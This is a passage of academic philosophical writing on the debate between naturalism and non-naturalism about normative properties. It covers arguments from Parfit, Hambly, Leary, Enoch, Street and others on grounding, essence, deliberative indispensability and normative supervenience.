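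Parfit could object that this is the wrong sort of information, since it is about which acts comply with Kant's principle rather than about what to do. Naturalists can reply that if you have promised to pay Mark Twain, finding out that he is Samuel Clemens will change whom you pay, even though both names refer to one man. Similarly, if Mara already intends to do what she ought to do, learning that this is whatever produces the most happiness would change how she decides. So the claim can be useful even if it concerns only one property. But naturalists still need to explain how Mara thinks of that property before she makes the discovery.

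### "Just too different"

Many non-naturalists think we don't need an argument this complicated. Parfit says that heat could not have turned out to be a shade of blue, and that rivers could not be sonnets. Anyone who understands the words can rule these identities out without research. He thinks that, for much the same reason, normative facts could not be natural facts. David Enoch says the two are "just too different".

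Paakkunainen (2018), in *The "Just Too Different" Objection to Normative Naturalism*, examines this suspicion. The obvious reply for a naturalist is to ask what the difference is. If it is only that normative thoughts guide action and descriptive thoughts don't, this may be a difference between two ways of thinking about the same facts. If it is that natural facts can't have authority over us, naturalists deny this, and their opponents need to give a reason for it. Copp (2020), in *Just too different*, also tries to defuse the intuition. He describes naturalists as thinking that moral properties resemble meteorological and economic properties in every metaphysically important respect. Being in a recession also seems very different from anything in physics, but few people conclude that recessions are non-natural.

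But Parfit's claim is stronger than an appeal to how things seem. As Howard and Laskowski describe it in *The World is Not Enough* (2021), anyone who has normative concepts can tell from her grasp of them alone that no reduction is possible. Tisthammer defends a similar claim about the moral "ought". He thinks part of the word's ordinary meaning is that moral oughts do not have only descriptive characteristics. If he is right, a naturalist can still say that people have built a mistake into the word, as they did when they thought atoms were indivisible by definition. She would then have to admit that her own "ought" differs slightly from the ordinary one.

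In *What Normativity Cannot Be*, Bedke (2020) argues that the best and perhaps the only plausible way to support Parfit is to say that normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they are about. "Water" does not do this, because we can understand the word without knowing what water is made of. Some philosophers think that "pain" does, because anyone who has felt pain knows what it is. If "ought" also revealed the nature of its property, and that nature was not descriptive, naturalism would be false. Bedke admits that this premise about normative concepts is highly controversial. It also seems to claim too much, since people can think hard for years about what they ought to do and still have no idea what sort of property they have been thinking about.

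### Hambly's argument from rational disbelief

Hambly's argument is about naturalists who, like Boyd, think we can learn only from experience which natural property a normative property is. It adapts an objection to the theory that pain is a brain state. J. J. C. Smart discussed that objection in 1959 and credited it to Max Black. Hambly's argument would also apply to Schroeder's claim about what it is to be a reason.

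The argument starts with how a rational person can disbelieve a true identity. Water could not have been anything but H2O, so there is no possible world in which someone who denies that water is H2O is right. We can still describe how she takes the world to be. She thinks of water as the clear liquid that fills lakes, and she believes that this liquid has some other structure. There is a possible world in which the clear liquid that fills lakes is not H2O.

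Now suppose that the property of being what one ought to do is the property of producing the most happiness, and that Mara rationally disbelieves this. By analogy, she must think of what she ought to do by way of some property that, in her view, doesn't coincide with producing the most happiness. Hambly asks whether she would use normative words to describe that property.

Suppose she would not. Perhaps she thinks of what she ought to do as whatever people desire to desire her to do. Then, once she had enough descriptive information, she could work out what she ought to do just by reflecting on her concept. That would make her concept definable in the way Jackson proposes, and Boyd's kind of naturalist denies that it is.

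Suppose instead that she thinks of it as whatever it is fitting for her to intend. Fittingness is a normative property, so this naturalist must say that it too is identical to some natural property, and that we know this from experience. But someone could rationally disbelieve that identity as well, and explaining how would require yet another normative property. This regress would continue forever, but people don't have infinitely many ways of thinking about what they ought to do. The only remaining way to stop it is to accept a normative property that is not natural.

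Hambly considers whether Dowell and Sobel could avoid this. Perhaps Mara thinks of what she ought to do by way of a descriptive property shared by the acts on an agreed list, and she learned from experience that people ought to do these acts. Hambly replies that she could have learned this only if she already had another way of telling what people ought to do, and that is what we wanted to explain.

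Another possible reply is that people can have two ideas of one thing without associating different properties with them. Ned Block describes someone who once heard of a Polish politician and a Polish composer, both called Paderewski. They were the same man, but this person thinks there were two, and he has forgotten everything that distinguished them. Hambly answers that the person has two ideas only because he first learned about Paderewski in two different ways. Hambly adds that the person's belief matches a possible world, namely one with two famous Poles of that name.

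Hambly points out that normative uncertainty differs from the uncertainty we express with words such as "I" and "here", which may seem to offer a better model. Someone who knows every descriptive fact could still wonder whether she is in Australia or America if there is a person exactly like her in each place, even though her picture of the world is missing no property. A spectator who can see both people has nothing left to wonder about. But a spectator who knew every descriptive fact about Mara could be just as unsure as she is about whether she ought to stop.

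The most doubtful step is the claim that we must specify a possible world to explain rational disbelief. Hambly admits he hasn't conclusively established this and challenges naturalists to find another explanation. They could try appealing to what the concept of ought does. For Mara to conclude that she ought to stop is, at least normally, for her to be ready to stop. She can therefore accept that stopping would produce the most happiness without having settled what she ought to do, and it is reasonable for her to treat these as separate questions even if they concern one property. In 2013 Helen Yetter-Chappell and Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a similar strategy for answering other arguments against naturalism, though they thought significant challenges remained.

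This explains why the two questions feel different, but it less clearly explains what Mara believes about the world when she denies the identity, or what evidence could show her that she was wrong. A chemist could show someone that the liquid in lakes is H2O because they already agreed about which liquid was in the lakes. If people disagree about which acts they ought to do, no experiment of that kind will settle which property those acts share. Boyd would say that moral inquiry as a whole supplies the evidence. He may be right, but his answer depends heavily on the claim that our moral beliefs were roughly accurate to begin with.

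Hambly also leaves naturalists two options. They can say that we know the identities without relying on experience, which would bring most of them back to something like Jackson's view. Or they can deny that normative properties are identical to natural ones and say instead that natural facts fully ground normative facts. Hambly thinks the second option is more promising, and his argument gives no reason to reject it.

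## What does it mean to say that normative facts are sui generis?

On Hambly's second option, natural facts, such as the cyclist's injury, fully explain why Mara ought to stop, but her obligation is a different fact from any of these. Whether someone who takes this option is still a naturalist depends on what it means for normative properties to be sui generis, and non-naturalists have meant several things by the term.

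When non-naturalists call normative properties sui generis, they clearly mean more than that these properties aren't natural. Suppose that for an act to be wrong is for God to forbid it. Wrongness would then be a supernatural property, but it wouldn't be sui generis. Non-naturalists reject this theory as firmly as they reject the theory that goodness is pleasure.

### Identity, grounding and essence

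The simplest definition of non-naturalism is that normative properties are not identical to properties of any other kind. Leary (2021), in *What is Non-Naturalism?*, argues that this definition doesn't help until we know what the other kinds are. If they are the non-normative properties, the definition is trivial, because even naturalists agree that no property is both normative and non-normative.

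If descriptive properties are the properties that descriptive words refer to, non-naturalism is too easy to refute. Leary borrows an example from Eklund, in which aliens overhear us using the word "right" and have only a vague idea of what it means. They introduce their own word, "thgir", for whatever property we are talking about. They don't use it to decide what to do or to blame anyone, so it seems to be a descriptive word. Yet it refers to rightness, and would do so even if rightness were sui generis, so rightness would count as a descriptive property either way.

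We could instead list the other kinds of property as natural, supernatural and so on, but then we need to explain why negative charge, pain, being a toaster and being a city all count as natural. A popular answer is that facts about toasters and cities hold entirely because of facts that scientists study. This suggests defining non-naturalism in terms of grounding, as the view that at least some normative facts are not fully grounded in natural or other non-normative facts.

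Russ Shafer-Landau's theory shows that the two definitions can classify the same view differently. A statue is not identical to the lump of clay it consists of, since the lump would survive being squashed flat and the statue would not. But the clay constitutes the statue, and facts about the clay seem to explain fully why there is a statue there. Shafer-Landau thinks that natural properties constitute moral properties in the same way. He is therefore a non-naturalist by the identity definition, and he calls himself one. By the grounding definition he is apparently a naturalist, because the natural features of a cruel act would fully explain why it is wrong. A naturalist who defines her own view in terms of grounding may therefore have no disagreement with him.

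The grounding definition also needs revising. Suppose stopping is right entirely because it would produce the most happiness. We can still ask why producing the most happiness makes an act right. Leary thinks a good answer has to mention rightness, perhaps by saying that it is part of the nature of rightness that producing the most happiness makes an act right. But that answer is another fact about rightness, and if anything explains it, the explanation will have to mention rightness too. So there will always be some normative fact that non-normative facts do not fully ground. On this definition, non-naturalism would then be true for reasons that have nothing to do with normativity, since the same reasoning applies to biology.

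Gideon Rosen avoids this by considering only particular normative facts, such as the fact that Mara's stopping is right. On his definition, a non-naturalist says that at least some of these facts are not fully grounded in non-normative facts. Scanlon and David Enoch fit the definition well. They think a migraine is bad partly because it hurts and partly because of a general principle that pain is bad.

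Moore fits this definition of non-naturalism less well. In 1942 he wrote that he had always supposed a thing's goodness depends on its natural properties, and he didn't mention any principles that help explain it. Leary takes him to mean that natural facts fully ground the fact that something is good. Moore called goodness non-natural because he thought nobody could define it, which is a claim about what goodness is, not what makes things good. It would be odd to define non-naturalism in a way that excluded him.

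Leary therefore proposes a definition in terms of essence. A property's essence can include facts about it without including a definition. For example, we may be unable to define "or" without using the word, but it still seems to be part of what "or" is that, if it is raining, "it is raining or snowing" is true because it is raining. Similarly, a naturalist might say that nobody can define goodness, but that it is part of the nature of goodness that whatever is pleasant is good. On Leary's definition, a non-naturalist holds that the essences of some normative properties are not built up from non-normative properties and do not include any non-normative condition that is enough for something to have the property.

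This allows non-naturalists to say that natural facts fully ground every particular normative fact. Leary holds such a view. She suggests that badness has no definition, but that it is part of the nature of *pain* that certain nerve activity is enough for someone to be in pain, and that anyone in pain is experiencing something bad. So the nerve activity grounds the pain, and the pain grounds the badness, although the essence of badness involves neither. Leary hopes that views like this will help answer the charge that non-naturalists leave a necessary connection unexplained.

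### Is similarity a better test?

McPherson and Plunkett (2022), in *Ground, Essence, and the Metaphysics of Metanormative Non-Naturalism*, use what they call the Painful Hypothesis to object to definitions of this sort. On this hypothesis, painfulness is a natural property, nothing more basic grounds facts about which experiences are painful, and badness is the same property as painfulness. Each claim is controversial, but anyone who accepted all three would surely be a naturalist about badness. Yet nothing would ground the fact that the cyclist's experience is bad, so Rosen's definition makes the hypothesis a form of non-naturalism. An earlier version of Leary's definition does the same, because if painfulness is fundamental, we can't state its essence in other terms.

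Leary's current definition starts from a list of paradigm scientific and supernatural properties and treats everything on it as non-normative in kind. She could add painfulness to the list, which would make the hypothesis naturalist. McPherson and Plunkett think the current definition fails too, and adding painfulness does look rather convenient, since the list would settle the case before the notion of essence was applied.

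They also doubt that Leary's account of pain makes badness special. Perhaps a joke can be funny only by being witty, ribald or absurd, and perhaps wit is by nature connected both to ordinary facts about the joke and to being funny. Humour would then have the structure Leary describes, but few people would conclude that being funny is unlike anything in nature.

McPherson and Plunkett think that grounding is the wrong tool, because it concerns which facts are more basic, whereas non-naturalists say that normative and natural properties are deeply unlike. Properties can be equally basic and still differ in how alike they are. If the experiences of red and orange and the property of negative charge were all equally basic, the experience of red would still be more like the experience of orange than like negative charge. They suggest that normative properties are sui generis if they are objectively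 similar to one another and the class they form is not part of a wider class of the relevant kind, such as the class of natural properties. On this account, the Painful Hypothesis correctly counts as naturalism.

The similarity definition seems closest to what people mean when they say that normative facts are "just too different". But Leary had already questioned whether negative charge, toasters and cities are strikingly similar to one another. If they aren't, it is hard to say what wider class normative properties are supposed to fall outside. We would also still have to say what normative properties have in common. Leary's definition is more precise, although it may misclassify some properties.

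### What deliberation needs

Enoch makes the best-known recent case for non-naturalism. His view, which he calls robust realism, is that there are irreducibly normative truths, which we discover rather than create. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of the arguments in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* concerns when we may refuse to compromise. If you want to see a film and your friend wants to play tennis, it would be wrong to insist on the film just because you prefer it. But if your friend wants to torment a dog, you needn't look for a compromise. Enoch thinks this difference is hard to explain if morality depends on our own attitudes. The argument is some evidence that morality is objective, which many naturalists also believe.

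His other main argument, which he published in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), is meant to rule out naturalism as well. Enoch doesn't claim that irreducibly normative truths help to explain what we observe, so he can grant Harman that point. He claims that we need them in order to deliberate:

1. If something is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
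2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Something is indispensable to a project, in this sense, if removing it would take away our reason for engaging in it. To support the third step, Enoch distinguishes deliberating from merely picking. Mara merely picks when she takes one of two identical boxes of cereal from a shelf, but when she deliberates about whether to train as a doctor, she is trying to find the answer that makes most sense. This would be pointless if she thought no answer was better or worse than another. Finding out what she wants wouldn't be enough, because she can also ask whether to act on her desires.

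A naturalist can accept most of this. Perhaps deliberation assumes that some answers are better than others, but it isn't clear why the better answers must be *irreducibly* normative. If Mara thinks she ought to do whatever would produce the most happiness, she can deliberate by working out how happy each career would make people. To rule this out, Enoch needs a separate reason to think that no natural fact could be what she is looking for, and he relies heavily on the idea that normative and natural facts are just too different. People who don't share that idea have little reason to accept the third step.

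The first step has attracted more criticism, including from McPherson and Plunkett in *Deliberative Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*. If we need to believe something to carry on with our lives, that seems to give us a practical reason to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. For example, if Mara could face each day only by believing that her children would never fall ill, her need for that belief would not be evidence that they would stay healthy.

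Enoch replies that science depends on the same kind of justification. Scientists believe in protons because protons are part of the best explanation of what they observe. This assumes that a theory that would explain things well is likely to be true. We can't defend that assumption as the best explanation of past successes without relying on the method we are trying to justify. Enoch and Joshua Schechter suggest that we are justified in relying on this method because we can't rationally give up trying to explain the world, and we couldn't succeed without some such method. If so, deliberation should justify beliefs in the same way. In his 2003 dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism*, Enoch called the deliberative kind of indispensability "just as respectable" as the explanatory kind.

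The reply is a good one, because our most basic methods of reasoning are very hard to justify. But Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, argues that the analogy fails. A physicist who explains a vapour trail by mentioning a proton has succeeded only if there was a proton. By contrast, Mara's deliberation seems to need only her *belief* that there is a right answer. If there were no normative truths, she could think the same thoughts and make the same decision. Enoch can say that her deliberation would then have failed, since she was trying to find the right answer and there wasn't one. This is true, but it isn't evidence that such attempts ever succeed.

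In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to restore the connection with truth by starting from inquiry. She argues that creatures like us can't inquire successfully without believing in robust normative facts, and that this justifies the belief. This is an improvement, because successful inquiry leads to truths, but it doesn't follow that everything an inquirer needs to believe is true. For example, a scientist may finish a difficult project only because she overestimates her chances.

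### Truths without a special part of reality

Parfit and Scanlon agree with Enoch that normative truths are irreducible, but they deny that this commits them to a strange region of reality. Parfit compares normative truths with mathematical ones. There are prime numbers greater than 100, and this would be true even if no part of reality contained numbers. Likewise, he thinks there are reasons to help people in pain, but reasons exist only in a sense that has no implications for what the world contains.

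Scanlon divides what we say into domains, such as mathematics, science and practical reasoning. Each has its own standards for settling what exists. To find out whether there is a prime number between 90 and 100, we do arithmetic, and to find out whether Mara has a reason to stop, we think carefully about reasons. A domain's claims may still be false if they conflict with another domain. For example, the claim that witches cause illness conflicts with science. Scanlon thinks claims about reasons do not conflict with other domains in this way.

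Many people suspect that this is an attempt to have normative facts without accepting the metaphysical commitments they bring. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021), in *Anything but Quiet*, is sympathetic to both views but argues that they depend on substantial metaphysical claims. He develops Parfit's view using the idea of a truthmaker, which is whatever in the world makes a truth true. Parfit seems to need truths that have no truthmakers, and philosophers often consider it illegitimate to posit such truths. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh suggests that Parfit could reply that necessary truths are trivial in a special sense. Two and two make four however things are, so perhaps the world doesn't have to contain anything for this to be true. Basic normative truths might be similar.

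That reply does distinguish Parfit's view from that of Enoch, who thinks that normative truths require something of the world. But the reply is itself a metaphysical claim, and a critic can reject it. The contrast is also smaller than it first appears because, as Leary points out, if reality includes everything that exists even in Parfit's wide sense, then Parfit too must say that science leaves out part of reality.

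Rival concepts like Eklund's "ought\*" raise a further difficulty for Scanlon. Suppose another community has a domain of "reasons\*", whose standards imply that the cyclist's pain is no reason\* for Mara to stop. Their claims don't conflict with science either, so by Scanlon's test they seem as secure as ours. Enoch could say that there are normative facts that favour asking about reasons rather than reasons\*, though it is unclear whether this would help.

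### Why should we care about them?

According to *A critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism*, Shamik Dasgupta asks why anyone should promote the sui generis property that non-naturalists believe in, finds no answer and concludes that the property can't be goodness. Replying that the property is goodness doesn't answer his question, because calling a property "goodness" doesn't give us a reason to promote it. Mackie had a related worry, that a property that by its nature required us to promote it would be too strange to exist.

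A non-naturalist can reply that the question misreads her view. On that view, Mara's reason to stop is the cyclist's pain, and Mara needn't also care about the non-natural fact that the pain is a reason. If someone then asks why Mara should do what she has most reason to do, the non-naturalist can say that he is asking for a reason and has already been given one, the cyclist's pain.

I doubt that this reply would satisfy Dasgupta, and it does leave authority unexplained, since it gives no account of why one sui generis relation has a claim on us. This weakens one of the main attractions of non-naturalism, which was supposed to do better than naturalism on this point. It doesn't favour naturalism, though, because we can also ask why any natural property should have authority. Clarke-Doane goes further and suggests that we may not even need normative knowledge to settle what to do. If he is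 right, Enoch's third step is also in doubt, because deliberation could do without the truths that Enoch says it needs.

### What if they turned out not to exist?

Matt Bedke and Max Hayward argue that non-naturalism is morally objectionable. Suppose Mara believes that the cyclist's pain is bad and that badness is a non-natural property. She then seems committed to thinking that if there are no non-natural properties, the pain isn't bad. An infallible oracle then tells her that there are none. If she stops caring about the cyclist, she has let her concern for an injured woman depend on something that has nothing to do with the woman. If she still thinks the pain is bad, she seems irrational, because she ignores what follows from her own beliefs.

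Enoch replies that some conditionals are reasonable to believe but not to use in this way. You probably believe that if you have no brain, you have no thoughts. But if a surgeon showed you convincing evidence that your skull was empty, you would give up that belief rather than conclude that you had no thoughts. Likewise, Mara can respond to the oracle by giving up non-naturalism and continuing to care about the cyclist. This isn't irrational if she was always more confident that pain is bad than that badness is non-natural.

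This seems to answer the objection where our moral beliefs are firm, but it is less clear what to say where they aren't. Suppose Mara is unsure whether the pain of insects is bad, and the oracle says that it lacks the non-natural property that human pain has. If she is a non-naturalist, she might reasonably become less concerned about insects, and Bedke would find this repugnant. But on her view, the oracle has told her that insect pain isn't bad. Trusting an infallible adviser about a difficult moral question is not obviously wrong, so the objection has less force than it seems to have when the oracle's news is about a remote metaphysical realm.

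The oracle case may be better evidence about what we ordinarily believe. In *A Menagerie of Duties?*, Bedke argues that normative judgements are not beliefs about non-natural properties, since people aren't disposed to give up those judgements when they accept that there are no such properties. A non-naturalist can reply that people often don't know what their beliefs are about. Someone who learned that there was no H2O in the sea would still believe that it contained water, and would conclude that chemists had been wrong about what water is. But a non-naturalist who gives this reply can't also claim that her theory is obvious to anyone who understands the word "bad".

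### How could evolved creatures know them?

In a 2006 paper, Street uses evolution to pose a dilemma for the view that some normative truths are independent of our attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, because creatures who cared for their children and avoided injury left more descendants. If this influence had no connection with attitude-independent normative truths, our values would match them only by an enormous coincidence. If evolution did favour ancestors who grasped such truths, we need to know how grasping them helped. It is simpler to say that caring for children helped people leave descendants, whether or not it was good. Street concludes that no normative truths are independent of our attitudes.

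Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the hardest form of this challenge is to explain why our normative beliefs match the normative truths as often as they do. His answer relies on the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, and so towards normative beliefs that are roughly true. Reasoning can then correct many of the mistakes. Normative truths had no influence on this process, but the match isn't a complete coincidence, because the fact that survival is good connects our evolved beliefs to the truths.

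Street can object that Enoch believes survival is good only because evolution disposed him to. If evolution had made us value dying young, someone could have used the same argument to show that those values were roughly true. Enoch may fairly reply that nobody can defend a whole class of beliefs without relying on some of them, since we also have to trust our senses when we study how reliable they are. But when we study perception, we discover that the objects we see cause us to see them. Enoch can't give a similar explanation, because on his account normative truths never influence our beliefs about them.

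## Does the normative supervene on the descriptive?

If a second Mara's situation matches the first's in every descriptive respect, it seems impossible that only one of them ought to stop. Now suppose the second Mara is in another possible world, another complete way things could have been. Could it be permissible for her to walk on?

Most philosophers think that two cases can't differ normatively unless they also differ descriptively. This includes most who think that normative facts, such as Mara's duty, are facts of their own kind. In Hare's classic example from 1952, if St Francis was a good man, then anyone with exactly his character and behaviour, in exactly his circumstances, would have been good too. Philosophers have often found this too obvious to need an argument, but some supervenience theses are much easier to defend than others.

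### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Three very small worlds that are descriptively alike illustrate how the theses differ. Each contains two identical roads. On one, Mara finds an injured cyclist, and on the other, Nora finds another injured cyclist in exactly the same situation. In the first world, Alder, both women ought to stop. In the second, Birch, both may walk on. In the third, Cedar, Mara ought to stop and Nora may walk on.

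According to weak supervenience, things in the same world that are alike descriptively are also alike normatively. This rules out Cedar but allows both Alder and Birch to be possible, because Mara and Nora are alike normatively within each of those worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that weak supervenience would even allow right acts to be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that obey Kant's categorical imperative in another.

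Strong supervenience also applies to things in different worlds. It rules out Cedar, and it implies that Alder and Birch can't both be possible. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, gives a formula for it. If N is the family of normative properties, B is the family of base properties and □ means "necessarily", the formula is:

□(∀F in N)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in B)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

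In words, necessarily, if anything has a normative property F, it also has some base property G such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. If F is being wrong, G might be causing pain for fun, or something far more complicated. The formula doesn't specify G, so people with very different moral theories can accept it. Removing the second □ gives weak supervenience.

According to global supervenience, any two possible worlds with the same overall pattern of base properties have the same overall pattern of normative properties. Alder and Birch therefore can't both be possible. But if we add one pebble to Birch, far from both roads, Birch differs descriptively from Alder, and global supervenience no longer rules out a difference in what the women ought to do. Strong supervenience still rules it out if the relevant base properties concern only what happens on the roads. If they include being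 in a world with an extra pebble, the two theses are much harder to tell apart. Philosophers generally agree that strong supervenience entails global supervenience, but they disagree about whether the reverse is true.

Our reaction to Mara's double seems to support the strong thesis. As Väyrynen says of St Francis, it doesn't seem to matter whether the duplicate is actual or merely possible.

### Which properties belong in the base?

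Philosophers most often say that normative properties supervene on *natural* properties, but supernatural differences may matter too. Suppose two worlds have the same physics, biology and human psychology, but in one of them a demon torments an angel. That world is surely worse, though the two don't differ in any natural property. This is a problem even if angels don't exist, since the thesis is about every possible world and angels may be possible.

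If the base contains all *non-normative* properties, it can include facts about angels, but the supervenience thesis then causes trouble for some naturalists. Suppose goodness is the same property as pleasantness, and two worlds could differ only in how much pleasantness they contain. Pleasantness is then a normative property, so these worlds differ normatively without differing in the base. This view of goodness may be false, but a thesis that is supposed to be common ground shouldn't rule it out. Putting every property into the base would avoid the problem, but it would make the thesis trivial, because any normative difference would then be a difference in the base.

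Jackson's base consists of the properties that *descriptive* words pick out, but a language like ours may have too few words to express every important difference between worlds. The thesis could also become trivial again. The aliens' word "thgir" seemed to be descriptive although it referred to rightness, and if such words count, the base includes rightness itself.

McPherson gives a more neutral formulation in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*. Applied to normative properties in general, his proposal counts any property as a base property unless it is a sui generis normative property or its correct analysis has to mention such properties. The base can include both pleasantness and the torments of angels. If naturalism is true, it also includes rightness, which then supervenes trivially on itself. An error theorist who thinks there could be no normative properties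 can also accept the supervenience thesis, since nothing could then differ normatively. *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024) expresses sympathy for this sort of formulation and limits its own supervenience thesis to authoritative normativity.

Sturgeon doubts that there is any one supervenience thesis that everyone accepts. He accepts that moral properties supervene on natural ones, but only because he is a naturalist, and he thinks people who reject naturalism can reject this thesis too. McPherson's formulation addresses much of this worry, because people on every side can accept it. But they would accept it for different reasons, and a naturalist would learn nothing from it, because it is substantial only if non-naturalists are right about what normative properties are. From here on, cases "match descriptively" if they have the same base properties in McPherson's sense.

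### Concepts, properties and judgements

The formula for strong supervenience contains "necessarily" twice, and the word could mean something different each time. A claim is conceptually necessary if it is true just because of the concepts involved, like the claim that all bachelors are unmarried. We discovered by studying the world that gold has atomic number 79, but this is still metaphysically necessary, because atoms with a different number of protons wouldn't be gold.

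If both necessities were conceptual, some description of Mara's situation would imply, by the meanings of the words alone, that she ought to stop. Moore's open question argument makes this hard to believe. Many philosophers therefore prefer a mixed thesis. They think it is a conceptual truth that every wrong act has *some* base property that metaphysically necessitates its wrongness, but that we can't identify this property from our concepts alone. Others say that both necessities are metaphysical, while Gideon Rosen and Kit Fine replace the second with normative necessity, which they take to be weaker than metaphysical necessity.

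Hare's example suggests that supervenience is a conceptual truth, but it doesn't establish this. If someone insisted that one act was right and another was wrong, although they were alike in every other way, you might conclude that he didn't understand the word "right". But you might think something similar about a person who insisted that the earth has no moon, and it isn't a conceptual truth that the earth has one. When someone denies something very obvious, it is often charitable to suppose that he means something unusual. This is less plausible when philosophers deny supervenience because of an argument, since they seem to understand the word "right".

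There is also a supervenience thesis about judgements, according to which anyone who believes two cases match descriptively but still judges them differently is making a mistake. The mistake could be that at least one of the judgements is false or unjustified, that the person is misusing a concept, or that judging in this way is morally wrong. Expressivists can accept this thesis without accepting that there are normative properties. Hare, for example, thought that we use moral language partly to teach people our standards, and that nobody could learn a standard from us if we applied it differently to matching cases. Critics reply that teaching requires us to be consistent only about cases fairly similar to those we actually meet. The need to teach standards therefore explains why we shouldn't treat Mara and her neighbour differently, but not why we must be consistent about every possible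 world.

### Generalising from examples

The usual argument for supervenience begins with particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no act could be right if it matched his in how much was stolen and how, what was done with the money, how far the customers trusted the manager, and all the consequences. The same is true of committing genocide and of insulting your neighbour's hat. It would be strange to accept a very long list of such impossibilities without accepting something that unifies them, so we have some reason to accept a general supervenience thesis.

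Joseph Raz doubted the general thesis because it explains so little. It doesn't tell us which features of an act make it wrong, or guarantee that we could ever find out. McPherson replies that it explains all the specific impossibilities, such as why two descriptively matching acts of theft can't differ morally. *The Truth in The Truth in Particularism* (Roberts 2023) defends Raz's argument and discusses this reply. Raz does seem to have a point, since saying that no matching acts can differ hardly explains why two matching thefts can't. But examples can support a general claim that doesn't explain them. Kepler, for example, had good evidence that planets move in ellipses long before Newton explained why.

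Henry Sidgwick gave a reason to accept supervenience that depends less on examples. He wrote that among physical facts we find "an accidental or arbitrary element in which we have to acquiesce". The number of particles the universe began with may be one example. But he thought we can't accept such unexplained differences between right and wrong. If Mara ought to stop and her double may walk on, something must explain the difference, and if their situations match, nothing seems able to explain it.

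Sidgwick used this idea as a practical rule against making unjustified exceptions in moral reasoning. Supervenience alone is much too weak to rule out such exceptions, since it is compatible with a principle that everyone must always do what Sidgwick wants. But his idea gives us a reason to prefer strong supervenience to weak. If Alder and Birch were both possible, nothing would explain why the women had a duty in one but not in the other.

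### Conceiving of either verdict

Hills, in *Supervenience and Moral Realism*, questions how much we can learn from examples of this sort. It seems inconceivable that someone could do everything Hitler did and be a moral paragon, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills suggests that this may only be because we find it distasteful to imagine. When less is at stake, as when someone tells a lie out of kindness, we can conceive of the same lie being either permissible or wrong.

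In *Moral supervenience*, Hattiangadi (2018) makes a similar argument using the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver turns it onto another track, where it will kill one. Suppose the driver is permitted to turn it, because utilitarianism is true and this would save more lives. Deontologists, who think we must obey certain duties whatever the consequences, may say that turning it is wrong. They would then be mistaken, but not confused about the word "wrong". So we can conceive of a world that matches ours descriptively but in which the driver is not permitted to turn the trolley. Hattiangadi argues that non-naturalists should accept that such a world is possible.

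McPherson replies to Hills that uncertainty about the correct verdict doesn't show that both verdicts are possible. If you have forgotten plutonium's atomic number, you can conceive of its being 94 and of its being 84, but you shouldn't conclude that some possible plutonium atoms have 94 protons and others have 84. Every possible plutonium atom has the same number. Similarly, you may be unsure whether a kind lie is permissible while being confident that two perfectly matching lies couldn't differ in permissibility.

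This is a good reply to the argument from uncertainty, but Hattiangadi has a further argument that non-naturalists can't treat morality like chemistry. We can conceive of water's not being H2O because we can imagine lakes full of some other liquid. If "good" worked like this, some descriptive fact would settle what it referred to. But in a variant of Moral Twin Earth, a community called the Evils think that anything painful is to some extent good, and they still seem to disagree with us about goodness. Hattiangadi takes this to show that no principle connecting pain or pleasure with goodness fixes what the word refers to, and concludes that moral words pick out the same sui generis properties however the world turns out. So when we conceive of a world in which turning the trolley is wrong, we are conceiving of an act that really is wrong, not one with some other property that resembles wrongness.

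Words for natural properties could still raise a problem for the argument. If "mass" refers to whatever plays a certain role in physics, the world we conceive of might contain something other than mass that plays the same role, and so differ descriptively from ours. Hattiangadi replies that it would be very odd if the permissibility of killing one to save five depended on the inner nature of mass, and this seems right.

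A better objection to the argument is that ideal reflection might rule out this world. A student may be able to conceive of a mathematical conjecture as true and also as false, but if it is true, it is necessarily true, and a proof would show that the idea of its being false was never coherent. Many non-naturalists think that we can know basic moral principles without relying on experience, much as we know mathematics. If so, someone who had reflected perfectly would find that the deontologist's world conflicts with something she knows. Hattiangadi argues that non-naturalists can't explain such knowledge by saying that descriptive facts are identical to moral facts, fully ground them, or are part of their essence. But non-naturalists could hold that we know the principles directly, without deriving them from any of these relations. This is far from a complete account of moral knowledge, but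 anyone defending the argument against supervenience needs a reason to think that it is false.

### Holism and courage

Roberts questions whether we can even set up the comparison between Mara and her double. In *Why believe in normative supervenience?* (2018), she mainly argues that supervenience isn't a conceptual truth, because our concepts leave open two views that don't fit the usual arguments for it.

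On a radical form of holism, a feature that makes one act wrong may make another right, and wrong acts needn't have anything in common except being wrong. This is compatible with supervenience, as Roberts accepts. If the context can always change whether an act is wrong, we can include the whole context, in every detail, in the supervenience base.

The other view concerns thick properties, such as courage, cruelty and kindness. Jonathan Dancy and James Griffin had already raised similar doubts. Dancy's position seems to imply that an action could be brave in one world but not in another that matches it in every non-ethical respect. In Roberts's example, an act is wrong because it is cruel, and it may be cruel because it gratuitously harms an innocent person. But "gratuitously" means without justification, and an innocent person is one who has done nothing wrong. Each time we explain one normative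 word, we may need others, and nothing in our concepts guarantees that we will reach a purely descriptive explanation.

If we never do, we may be wrong to think we can imagine Mara's double by copying only the descriptive facts, because we might include normative facts without noticing. For example, we may picture the double ignoring a *serious* injury with no *good* excuse, and then she seems to be doing something wrong. Roberts replies similarly to people who defend supervenience by saying that morality requires us to be consistent. We must make the same judgement when the same reasons are present, but those reasons may include the fact that an act is cruel.

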